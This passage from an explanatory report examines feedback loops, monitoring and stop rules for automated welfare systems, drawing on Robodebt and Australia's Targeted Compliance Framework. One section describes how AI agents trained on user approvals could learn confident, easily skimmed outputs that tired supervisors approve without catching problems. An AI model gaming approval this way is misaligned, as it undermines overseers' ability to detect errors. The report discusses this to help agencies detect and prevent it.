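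New participants began with almost no bias, choosing "more sad" about 50% of the time. This rose to about 56% in the rounds when they saw the AI's answers. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, far more often than when another person did. In other experiments, participants underestimated how much a biased AI had influenced them, while an accurate AI improved their judgement.

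The face experiment covers only one trip around the loop, from people to the AI and back to other people. The researchers didn't train another AI on the influenced answers to see whether the bias kept growing. Like the nurses, the participants couldn't look up the answer in a record. The results still give an agency a reason to collect some answers from people who haven't seen the machine's output, because people can't reliably tell how much it has affected them.

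Mitchell and colleagues describe a related loop for AI agents. Developers often train and evaluate these systems using signals from users, such as approvals and complaints. An alert supervisor might read a plan closely and refuse it, but a tired one may approve anything that sounds fluent. If the developer counts each approval as a success, training favours outputs that win approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Supervisors then find it even harder to notice problems. This can happen without the developer intending it, because the system is rewarded for approval instead of correct action.

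Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop but didn't measure it. They cite separate evidence for parts of it, including findings that people get tired of approving requests and that users prefer AI models that agree with them. None of this shows that a deployed system's output became easier to skim because its supervisors were tired. They propose checking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or skimmable as its users show signs of fatigue. A benefits office whose software drafts its own explanations could do the same by comparing the drafts reviewers see early and late in a shift, and those from successive versions of the software.

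### Comparing four defences

Each defence deals with a different source of contamination:

| Defence | What it helps correct | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review some cases at random | Records that exist only where the model looked | Reviewers' mistakes and the effects of decisions on people | Staff find fewer errors |
| Label cases without seeing the output | Reviewers who copy the machine | Bad rules and missing documents | More time per case |
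| Mark where each piece of data came from | Copies and old decisions that look like new evidence | Wrong or missing marks | Changes to databases and software |
| Delay retraining | Decisions that someone later overturns | Decisions that nobody challenges | An older model stays in use |

The 2022 Dutch analysis recommends random samples and control groups. Reviewing some random cases can have little effect on the number of errors found. Suppose staff review 1,000 files a month, all selected by the model, and that half of these files contain an error, compared with 5% of all files. Replacing 50 of the selected files with random ones cuts the number of errors found from 500 to about 478. After a year the agency has 600 random cases, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about two percentage points. But if staff ask people in the random sample for documents, they should send reminders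 and leave benefits in place while they wait, or the random cases will be contaminated too.

Hiding the system's output from reviewers is most useful on these random cases, because reviewers cannot infer anything from the fact that a case was selected. Two reviewers can judge the same file separately, and a third can settle disagreements. Files without enough evidence should count as unproven, as in the test before launch.

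Marking the origin of data means recording who or what produced each entry. For a debt, the agency could store whether the amount came from payslips or an average, whether the reviewer saw the software's figure, and whether the person agreed, disputed the debt or never replied. Then nobody would have to guess whether a payment was an admission. In Horizon, these records would have distinguished disputed shortfalls from accepted ones, and entries made by Fujitsu from those made by the operator.

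The marks help only if people and software use them. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The models read invented reports and estimated how likely a statement was to be true. Each report stated whether its observation was new or repeated and, if repeated, which earlier report it came from. A repeated observation should not change the estimate, however often it appears.

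The researchers compared ordinary training on the correct probabilities with a method that also penalised a model for changing its estimate after a repetition, or for reacting wrongly to new evidence. Both results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a statement is true:

| Measure | Model | Ordinary training | With the added penalties | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in updating on new evidence | Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 41% |
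| | Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Drift after eight repetitions | Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 91% |
| | Phi-4-mini | 1.11 | 0.12 | 89% |

If a statement starts at 50%, an upward drift of 1.01 would raise the estimate to 73% without any new evidence. A drift of 0.09 would raise it to only 52%. The better-trained models still responded to new observations about as well as before, so they hadn't simply stopped reacting.

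After ordinary training, the models barely distinguished a copy from a new observation, even though their input included the same labels. An agency that adds an "origin" column to its database and feeds that column to an existing model may therefore get little benefit.

Huang and colleagues assumed that every origin label was correct, which no benefits agency can rely on. They also used invented reports and simulated people. The new method trained the models on more versions of each example, so the gains reflect the whole training procedure and not just the penalties.

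Delaying retraining gives people time to appeal before their cases become training data. If a debt from March is overturned in September, a model trained in April will count it as a genuine debt. To avoid this, an agency could train only on cases whose appeal deadline has passed and whose appeals are over. The delay doesn't correct the records of people like Dana, who give up and pay. It also doesn't change whether a performative loop converges, or to what value. In the repayment example, retraining every two years instead of every year would still lead to 20%, only later, and at ε = 1.1 the prediction would still diverge.

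Random reviews and easier terms for a random group are the best place to start, because the model neither selects nor influences the evidence they produce. Without that evidence, an agency can't tell whether the other defences are working.

### The feedback-loop duty in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Developers must design these systems to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. An agency that builds its own system has the same duties.

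The article doesn't name the measures or set a limit for how much bias may remain. It would probably apply to a model like the Dutch one, which received new examples throughout its use. Its wording is less clear about a model that a developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version.

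## Monitoring a running system and deciding when to stop it

Random reviews keep training data clean and are also the best way to check whether a running system still makes correct decisions. Most other figures managers watch depend on what people do after getting a notice, and some look better when people give up.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in a random audit | How often decisions are wrong, including for people who never complain | Auditors who apply the software's own rule repeat its mistakes |
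| Reversals on appeal | Particular errors, with written reasons | Few people appeal, and the agency can give in before a ruling |
| Non-response | Letters that went to old addresses or that people couldn't follow | Managers may treat silence as agreement |
| Payment without contest | Debts that people accept | People also pay because they are tired or afraid |
| Repeat contacts | Problems that the first contact didn't solve | The number falls if the agency gets harder to reach |
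| Staff overrides | Faults that reviewers have spotted | The number falls if reviewers stop reading |
| Staff departures | A loss of people who can correct errors | People leave for many reasons, often long after the trouble starts |

Random audits are the hardest form of monitoring to distort, but only if the auditors check decisions directly against the law and the payslips. An auditor who accepted averaged income as proof of actual income would have approved every one of Robodebt's averaged debts.

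The other signals are most useful when compared with the audit. Suppose that over three months an agency's repeat calls fall by 30%, appeals fall by 40% and staff overrides fall by half. If the audit still finds the same share of wrong notices, the likelier explanation is that people have given up on calling and appealing and that reviewers have stopped reading the notices, though a manager would probably report all three declines as improvements.

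An agency can also check the debts of people who don't complain. It could randomly select 50 people who paid without contest and 50 who never replied, and recalculate their debts from payroll records. Staff departures need a similar follow-up, because the totals give little indication of why people left. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer whose warnings about Robodebt had no effect, would be counted as an ordinary retirement. Someone outside the programme could briefly interview everyone who leaves and ask whether they had seen errors they weren't allowed to fix.

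### Why money collected doesn't show accuracy

Suppose an agency sends 8,000 correct notices and 2,000 wrong ones, each for A$1,000, and half of the people in each group pay. The agency collects A$5 million. Then a new software fault adds another 2,000 wrong notices. If half of those people pay too, the fault raises revenue by 20%, to A$6 million.

Robodebt's revenue was just as uninformative. The scheme recovered roughly A$750 million, according to Canberra Daily, but the government later had to refund nearly all of it.

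A programme that needs a financial measure could count only money from debts that staff have confirmed from payslips or payroll records, minus refunds and complaint-handling costs. That figure takes longer to produce and is usually smaller, so it is less attractive to anyone who has promised savings.

### What the appeal figures leave out

Appeals look like better evidence, because an independent person has examined each case. But suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 notices are wrong, 100 people appeal, and 90 of them win. Someone can calculate several percentages from these numbers:

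| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notices overturned | 90 ÷ 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Appeals that succeed | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Wrong notices that an appeal corrects | 90 ÷ 2,000 | 4.5% |
| Notices that are wrong | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 | 20% |

The agency can calculate the first two rows from its appeal records, and a press officer will prefer to quote the first. The 0.9% of notices that were overturned is only a lower bound on the error rate. The 90% in the second row can't be taken as the error rate for all notices, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The agency needs a random audit to calculate the last two rows.

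The percentage of notices overturned on appeal falls when appealing gets harder. If a longer form halves the number of appeals and 45 people win, the agency can announce that it overturned only 0.45% of its 10,000 notices.

Robodebt's appeal figures were very misleading. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts, of which about one in 2,000 reached a tribunal outside the department. The tribunal ruled against the scheme about 210 times, an overturn rate of about 0.03% of all the debts, even though none of them had a legal basis.

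Even that figure would have been hard to calculate while the scheme was running, because the department hadn't tagged Robodebt cases in its records. To find them for the Royal Commission, staff had to search debt files by hand for people whose earnings were identical from one fortnight to the next. They couldn't do this for the department's internal reviews, so the number of people who lost at that stage, or gave up after it, is still unknown. An agency can avoid this problem by recording with each decision which version of the rule produced it.

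### Telling a real change from chance

Appeal results are still useful for spotting a sudden change. Suppose another agency gets 200 appeals a week and normally reverses 10% of them, or 20. Some weeks will have 24 reversals and others 16 by chance alone. A control limit marks the point at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usual choice is three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the normal rate:

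0.10 + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.164

The upper limit is about 16.4%, so 33 reversals in a week should set off an investigation. How soon this happens depends on how far the true rate has risen:

| True reversal rate | Average time until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10%, so any alarm is false | About six years |
| 12% | About six months |
| 15% | About three weeks |
| 20% | About a week |

The limit therefore catches a big software fault quickly and a slow decline late. It also has to be higher when there are fewer appeals, because chance alone could then produce a higher rate. In a week with only 50 appeals, the limit rises to 22.7%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so if a legal aid office files 40 appeals about one fault, together they can push the rate over the limit. That would be a statistical false alarm, though the agency would still want to know about the fault.

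The rate also has a lower limit, 3.6%. A rate below this may mean that decisions have improved, but it may also mean that the agency has started conceding its weakest cases before anyone rules on them.

The biggest weakness of a control limit is that it detects only change, so a system that was wrong from its first day can have a steady chart. If people win 90% of their appeals every week, a normal rate based on past data will be 90%. An agency therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on this rate, chosen before launch, which would have been more useful than the chart in the case of Robodebt.

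### How Robodebt lost about 210 cases and carried on

The tribunal rulings should have been a balancing loop. Independent people had examined the evidence, and in many rulings they found fault with the method itself. Human Services accepted each loss but kept using income averaging on other people.

At the time, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal reviewed welfare decisions in two stages. The first held private hearings and did not publish its reasons. Appealing a loss to the second stage would have made the case public, but the department did not appeal any of the roughly 210 rulings. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that this was deliberate, because the department would have had to apply a second-stage loss to everyone, which would have ended the scheme.

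Reaching the tribunal was hard. People first had to go through two reviews inside the department, although the law required only one. The department also delayed the formal decision they needed before they could go there, so many were left arguing with the agency that had sent the letter.

Other outside checks failed for different reasons. The Ombudsman's office didn't use its strong powers, and its reports left out doubts about whether the scheme was legal. Parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert advice to find the legal flaw. Ministers deflected the #NotMyDebt campaign. Carney contrasts these failures with a 1977 dispute over unemployment payments that Australia's High Court settled within months.

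A rule about similar cases would have made it much harder for the agency to lose these cases and continue as before. Whenever a tribunal rejected a decision because of the method used to make it, the agency would have to appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Last-minute concessions would also have to count as losses. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rule by conceding strong cases before a ruling.

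### Why stopping gets harder every month

Escalation of commitment helps explain why nobody adopted such a rule. Suppose an agency raises 1,000 debts a week, each for A$2,000, by a doubtful method. Conceding one appeal always costs A$2,000, but applying the same ruling to everyone could cost up to A$20 million after ten weeks and A$200 million after a hundred. The longer the agency waits, the more attractive it looks to concede individual appeals instead of applying the ruling to everyone.

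The personal consequences of stopping a scheme also get worse the longer it runs. An official who stops it in the first month has caught a mistake, but after three years the same official has to explain three years of letters, as do the colleagues and ministers who defended them.

Some of the people involved may no longer have believed in Robodebt. If the department avoided appeals to keep the scheme alive, somebody understood that a higher ruling would threaten it. Sincere over-commitment and deliberate avoidance can both keep a failing system going, and we can't tell from the tribunal record alone how much each contributed.

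In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, but averaging continued until November 2019.

The UK government openly made a similar argument about Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age. The system assigned earnings to payment periods in a way that made some people's payments swing sharply. The government refused to change the scheme even after adverse findings about this method. Carney describes its successful argument, that rebuilding the system would cost too much, as "too big to fail".

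### What the 2026 corruption findings mean for self-reporting

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.
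- Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, during the investigation of the scheme.

The Commission found that the other four, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Kathryn Campbell and Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It decides on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court could not hear some of their key admissions. It agreed that serious maladministration had occurred, but stressed that such maladministration isn't necessarily corruption.

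On 27 February 2015, Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then deleted the references to averaging and added a statement that the way of assessing income would not change. Within a month the two officials knew that the scheme did use averaging, but by then they had come to believe that it was legal, because staff had long averaged incomes as a last resort.

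Some officials at Human Services had believed from the beginning that the scheme was lawful. A monitor who asked them would have got a sincere but wrong answer, so self-reporting can fail even if nobody lies.

Wilson's conduct fits escalation of commitment unusually well. The Commission concluded that she accepted an assurance in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging, and that she later discovered it did. When the Ombudsman began asking questions in 2017, she supported the position that the scheme was lawful instead of disclosing what had happened. Disclosure would have meant admitting that her department had not checked how the scheme was running.

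The Commission cleared Morrison because his portfolio had 51 proposals in that year's budget, and the ministers on the Cabinet committee mostly read short summaries from the finance department. The Commission also thought that even if he had asked why the proposal no longer needed a change in the law, the department would have passed the question down to the same officials, who would have said that they now understood the scheme better. A minister's or department head's signature is therefore weak evidence if everyone above the programme relies on the programme for information.

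Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that this lets ministers escape responsibility by saying nobody advised them. The NACC was deciding whether Morrison had been dishonest, a narrower question than whether a minister should answer for such a scheme. Either way, a monitor needs its own access to the records. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but withheld the instructions behind it, which would have shown that their explanation was false.

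Corruption investigations come too late to serve as a warning. The Commission at first declined to investigate the referrals, and its inspector found that decision flawed because of the commissioner's conflict of interest. The eventual report appeared eleven years after Withnell misled his colleagues.

### A model stop rule

A stop rule is useful only if it can work when the people running the programme don't want to stop. This one is for an invented agency that sends 10,000 debt notices a week and gets 200 appeals:

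| Trigger | Who supplies the figure | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| At least 21 wrong decisions in a random monthly sample of 400 | An outside auditor, who draws the cases directly from the database | Suspend recovery under the rule |
| A court finds the rule unlawful, or the agency loses three tribunal cases in a quarter for the same reason | The court or tribunal, which sends its rulings to the auditor | Suspend recovery from everyone in the same position, even during an appeal |
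| At least 33 reversals in a week with 200 appeals | The tribunal and the internal review office | Audit an extra sample within ten working days |
| More than 30% of people don't respond | The auditor, from mail and website logs | Stop raising debts from silence, and audit the people who didn't reply |
| More than 1,500 people are waiting for help | The auditor, from phone and mail logs | Halve the next week's notices |
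| Any of these figures is more than 14 days late | The auditor | Suspend recovery until it arrives |

The weaker signals lead to an audit or a smaller mailing because they have too many innocent explanations to justify stopping the system completely. The 1,500 limit is based on the assumed tipping point of 2,000 people in the earlier backlog example. The last row keeps managers from avoiding a stop by withholding bad news.

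The sample trigger corresponds to an error rate just above 5%. If the true rate is 3%, the audit has about a 1% chance each month of stopping the system unnecessarily. If the true rate is 8%, a stop is necessary, and the audit has about a 99% chance of causing it. At exactly 5%, the chance of a stop is 44%, which is acceptable because an agency that close to its limit should be fixing the rule anyway.

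The rest of the rule could read:

1. **Owner.** The agency's chief auditor owns the rule. The agency publishes the auditor's name and that of a deputy. Neither has a savings target or reports to the programme manager.
2. **Duty.** When a figure crosses a suspension threshold, the owner must suspend recovery within one working day. The owner has no discretion to wait for more evidence.
3. **Default.** Recovery stays suspended until the owner confirms in writing that the agency has found and fixed the cause.
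4. **Override.** Only the minister may overrule a suspension, and must publish the reasons the same day.
5. **Changes.** Nobody may change a threshold while a suspension is in force.

The override addresses the reasonable objection that an unelected auditor shouldn't be able to block a policy that an elected government has chosen. The minister can still continue, but can't later say that nobody mentioned the problem.

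To suspend recovery, the agency has to stop sending new letters and also stop deductions, penalties, interest and debt collectors for every debt that the rule produced. It keeps answering the phone and accepting evidence. When software decides whether people receive a benefit, the safe default is to keep paying the last amount that a person confirmed, because stopping the payments would hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect.

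### The cost of stopping too early or too late

A four-week stop delays the collection of real debts. On a debt of A$1,000, with interest at 5% a year, the delay costs about A$4. If it also makes 1% of debts impossible to collect, that adds A$10, for a total of A$14 per real debt. Suppose each wrong notice costs the agency A$200 in calls, reviews and refunds. If p is the share of notices that are wrong, stopping is cheaper when

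p × 200 > (1 − p) × 14

This is true when p is above 14 ÷ 214, or 6.5%. This calculation leaves out the harm to the person who gets a false debt. Valuing that harm at only A$300 lowers the break-even point to 14 ÷ 514, or 2.7%. The 5% threshold in the model rule lies between these two values.

Longer stops are harder to justify on these grounds. If real debts have to wait six months and 5% of them become uncollectable, the delay costs A$75 per real debt, and the break-even point, excluding the harm to people, rises to 27%. An agency that expects a long repair could have staff establish the largest debts from payslips in the meantime.

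None of this arithmetic applies to an unlawful rule, which the agency has to stop using whatever the error rate.

Stopping can also hurt the people who owe money. In the US Social Security case, an overpayment of about US$9,000 grew to US$62,000 while the agency took no action. Staff should therefore keep correcting current payments by hand when the facts are clear, even while leaving old debts alone. Frequent false alarms also do damage, because managers who have sat through several will start looking for ways around the rule.

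Stopping too late is harder to undo than stopping too early. An agency that stops too early can send the notices a month later, but one that stops too late has to find the people it harmed and pay them back, and some of the harm is permanent. Carney puts the eventual cost of Robodebt's repayments, write-offs and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

### What Australian law requires now

Human Services launched Robodebt even though its own 2014 analysis had found that averaged debts rarely matched those that staff calculated by hand. An agency that sets aside such a warning is unlikely to adopt a strict stop rule voluntarily. The Royal Commission recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how each system works, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could check.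 It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems.

Australia had not enacted this framework by late November 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government promised to develop a framework for federal agencies (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*), but did not introduce a bill with the announcement.

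Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill instead. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk ones and give the public a fast review. Chaney cites a recent case in which an algorithm decided older Australians' care funding for most of a year and no human could override it. The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no progress since the bill's introduction on 7 September.

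Some narrower rules exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions under that legislation. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. Carney points out that these explanations may reveal that a system exists but not how it works. Cabinet documents also remain exempt from freedom of information requests, so a future government could keep the details of a scheme in them.

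Outside bodies have gained powers since Robodebt, though most of these lead to a report or a recommendation:

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024 | Change individual decisions, publish key rulings and refer wider problems to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council | Can't order an agency to fix every similar case |
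| Administrative Review Council, revived in 2024 | Inquire into wider problems and report on what agencies did about them | Can decline to inquire |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigate, with wider access to records and a duty on agency staff to help since 2025 | Can only recommend changes |
| Federal Court | Declare a decision or method unlawful | Someone has to bring a case, which can take years |
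| National Anti-Corruption Commission | Compel evidence and make findings about individuals | Investigates corruption, which excludes most bad administration |

The tribunal's new referral power has had one early test. In 2024 a tribunal ruling found fault with how the department had assigned a person's earnings to payment periods. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly, and the tribunal's president referred the wider problem to the council that December. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. The department's response was much better than during Robodebt, although a subsequent pause in unlawful job-seeker cancellations came very late.

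An agency has three months to report what it has done about a referral. An agency sending letters at Robodebt's peak rate of 20,000 a week could send 260,000 in that time. The law doesn't require the agency to suspend the system while it prepares its report, or guarantee that the problem will be fixed.

The new tribunal also publishes few of its social security decisions. It had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June 2025 but had published only 104 decisions by the end of July. It now hears the second stage of these cases in private as well, so the public depends on the tribunal to choose the right rulings to publish.

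In November 2026, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, the government proposed an AI safety regulator (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Robodebt used a fixed formula that many definitions of AI would exclude, so to prevent a similar scheme, the regulator would need authority over ordinary software and the power to suspend it.

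## Correcting past decisions and restarting safely

Suspending a system prevents new wrong decisions but does not correct earlier ones. The agency still has to find the people it harmed, repay them, and decide when the system can run again. Australia is doing this with the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) began pausing the framework's penalties in July 2024 and restarted two parts of the system in October 2026.

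### How job seekers lose their payments

The framework dates from July 2018. Contractors called employment providers help most of the job seekers find work and record when someone misses a task without a valid reason. Each such failure earns a demerit. After three demerits in six months, the provider checks whether the person's tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia checks again, and if it finds that the person can manage the tasks, they enter the "Penalty Zone".

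There, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person then gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

A suspended payment may also be cancelled under a separate reconnection rule if the person does not do what the notice requires or give a valid reason within four weeks.

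### A choice that existed only in law

Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a payment after a persistent failure without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials also had to decide whether the penalty was the right response. It might not be, for example, if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

Parliament had added a response, in Ashby's sense, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither the software nor the working procedures changed to include it. When an officer recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. An officer took part in every case, but officers didn't consider the second question, whether to cancel the payment, and the software gave them no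 way to answer it.

DEWR's policy staff thought the new wording only described existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew the software cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the change in April 2021 and said a meeting was "critically important". When the two agencies met four days later, DEWR repeated that the bill wasn't meant to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

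Later quality checks missed the problem because staff at both agencies believed the automation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, so the tests would not reveal that the rules were out of date.

The same 2022 law required the head of DEWR, its Secretary, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy. The framework was still a draft in late October 2026.

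An agency can look for such gaps by finding every "may" in the law and asking to see the screen where an officer makes that choice. It should also count how often officers choose not to impose the penalty. If the software has cancelled every payment in several hundred cases, the officers probably have no real choice.

### Ten months from warning to pause

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter raise the problem |
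| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for persistent failures but doesn't announce it |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses reconnection cancellations because of a separate software fault |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman, and the Secretary follows up on 4 December |
| 28 November 2024 | DEWR mentions the July pause in its published statistics |
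| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary gives a Senate committee the number of people affected |
| 5–6 March 2025 | DEWR pauses payment reductions and some other cancellations |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected |

In DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), the Secretary said the department decided to stop "immediately" once the problem became clear in July 2024. This is true only when counting from July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted from September 2023 and called the delay of almost ten months unacceptable. DEWR had taken nearly six weeks just to request formal advice.

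The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice in March, but did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning. Instead of acting, DEWR waited while job seekers bore the risk. A rule requiring DEWR to stop when it received a written legal warning would have settled in advance whether to stop.

### Why the totals range from 45 to 310,000

The Ombudsman's total of 964 people covers only those who lost their payments for persistent failures. Other totals come from DEWR and welfare groups. Medianet (2025) carried a statement by the Australian Council of Social Service about the penalties that DEWR paused in March 2025. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) gives figures on the reconnection rule and an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres.

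| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 964 people, 985 decisions | Cancellations for persistent failures, 8 April 2022 to 4 July 2024 | Commonwealth Ombudsman and DEWR |
| 45 people | Automated reconnection cancellations after a decision to pause | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| 1,326 people | Software faults involving the Penalty Zone, some dating from 2018 | DEWR |
| Over 10,000 people | Failures behind the additional pauses of March 2025 | Medianet |
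| More than 80,000 cancellations | Reconnection cancellations in one year before the pause, lawful or not | The Antipoverty Centre |
| About 310,000 people | Economic Justice Australia's estimate of illegal cancellations | The Antipoverty Centre |

The 985 decisions outnumber the 964 people because some people lost their payment more than once. The 964 does not include the 45 people. It is unclear whether their cancellations came after the July pause, which didn't cover the reconnection rule, or after the September pause, which did.

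Software faults put the 1,326 people in the Penalty Zone too early or kept them there too long, so some wrongly lost money. DEWR repaid about 1,280 of them a total of A$1.23 million. Some of the 1,326 may also be among the 964, so adding the two figures could count people twice.

Economic Justice Australia's estimate of 310,000, the largest, probably covers nearly everyone who lost a payment under the reconnection rule. From December 2020 until the pause in September 2024, the software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people about two days less than the law allowed. At 80,000 cancellations a year, those 3.8 years would account for about 304,000. Many of these people might have missed the correct deadline too, so the estimate doesn't show how many would have kept their payments if the software had counted correctly.

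### What DEWR paid back

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) found DEWR's compensation process unfair and unreasonable. DEWR had reviewed all 964 people's cases but limited compensation to those who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964.

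That is an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks of benefit lost in a cancellation. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a further claim.

The other 313 people could send more information and ask for a second review, but only about one in six (54) had done so. Some of the rest may have had no case, but they had to produce evidence about events up to three years earlier, and DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when or why it had cancelled their payment. DEWR was correcting its own decisions, yet it put the burden of proof on the people affected, as Robodebt had. The letter telling people that they would get money also left out the amount.

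Many of the people affected were also poorly placed to argue their case. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

### How often providers were wrong

Before anyone reached the Penalty Zone, a provider had recorded the demerits that put them on that path. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that later checks overturned many providers' decisions:

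| Check | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia assessed 3,820 people's ability to do their tasks | July–September 2024 | 51% could not meet the requirements |
| Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone | April 2022–July 2024 | It rejected 27% after talking to the person |
| DEWR reviewed recorded failures that could lead to penalties | July 2022–July 2024 | It removed 17% to 19%, depending on the type |

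The 27% in the second row is better evidence than an appeal rate, because Services Australia investigates failures in the Penalty Zone whether or not the person complains. Its most common reasons for rejecting a failure were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement. In 7% of the rejected cases there had been no failure, for example because the person had attended on time or never received proper notice.

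Many assessments depended on newly disclosed information, which people may not have told the provider or the provider may not have recorded. The result therefore depended heavily on how well people could explain themselves to a stranger.

The software made that harder by suspending payments in the Penalty Zone as soon as a provider reported a failure. Other job seekers had five business days to respond before a suspension. Someone in the Penalty Zone could therefore be trying to prove a medical excuse while worrying about rent. DEWR says that in 90% of suspensions people meet the requirement before their next payment is due, but even a short suspension could be very stressful for someone without savings.

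DEWR did not make clear how it used these overturn rates to supervise providers. When it had too little data for a measure, it gave the provider a "moderate" rating, meaning that the provider met expectations, even though job seekers could lose their payment over missing evidence.

### What restarted in October 2026

In August 2026, DEWR's Secretary promised to resume each penalty only when satisfied that its software and decisions would follow the law (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). The first two penalties were due to resume on 26 October if testing succeeded, and they resumed on that date. DEWR expects the rest to resume in early 2027.

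| Penalty | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | Restarted |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work or not starting an accepted job | Restarted |
| Reduction or cancellation for persistent failures | Paused |
| Cancellation for refusing work | Paused |
| Penalties for losing a job through one's own behaviour | Paused |

The penalty for persistent failures, which accounted for the 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, is still paused. The government has promised to involve people in key decisions and to ensure they use discretion where the law requires it. Duggan linked resuming the paused penalties to these safeguards.

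Before it restarted cancelling payments for missed reconnection requirements, DEWR corrected the dates in its software. *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that new notices include why people have a requirement, what they must do and by when, and how to seek a review. DEWR also prepared training for providers.

Five welfare and legal groups on DEWR's own advisory group opposed the restart. According to The Antipoverty Centre, the groups said the department hadn't shown how it had fixed the unfair decisions, and that callers to customer service routinely waited more than three hours. Automated suspensions for other failures had also continued throughout the pause. The groups oppose all compulsory activities, so they would probably have objected to any restart. But the waiting times are a practical problem whatever one thinks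 of the policy, because someone with a four-week deadline may need to call for help.

The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre responded with a guide to job seekers' rights. Job seekers who know their rights can catch errors when they call, but only if staff answer the phone.

### Six steps to repair past decisions

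An agency that has suspended an unlawful or faulty rule can work through the past decisions in this order:

1. Freeze recovery. Stop all deductions, penalties and debt collection under the rule, then check a week later that none continued. DEWR's 45 late cancellations show why an instruction to stop isn't enough.
2. Find everyone affected. Search by rule and date in the agency's own records, without waiting for complaints. Include people who paid, gave up or left the benefit system.
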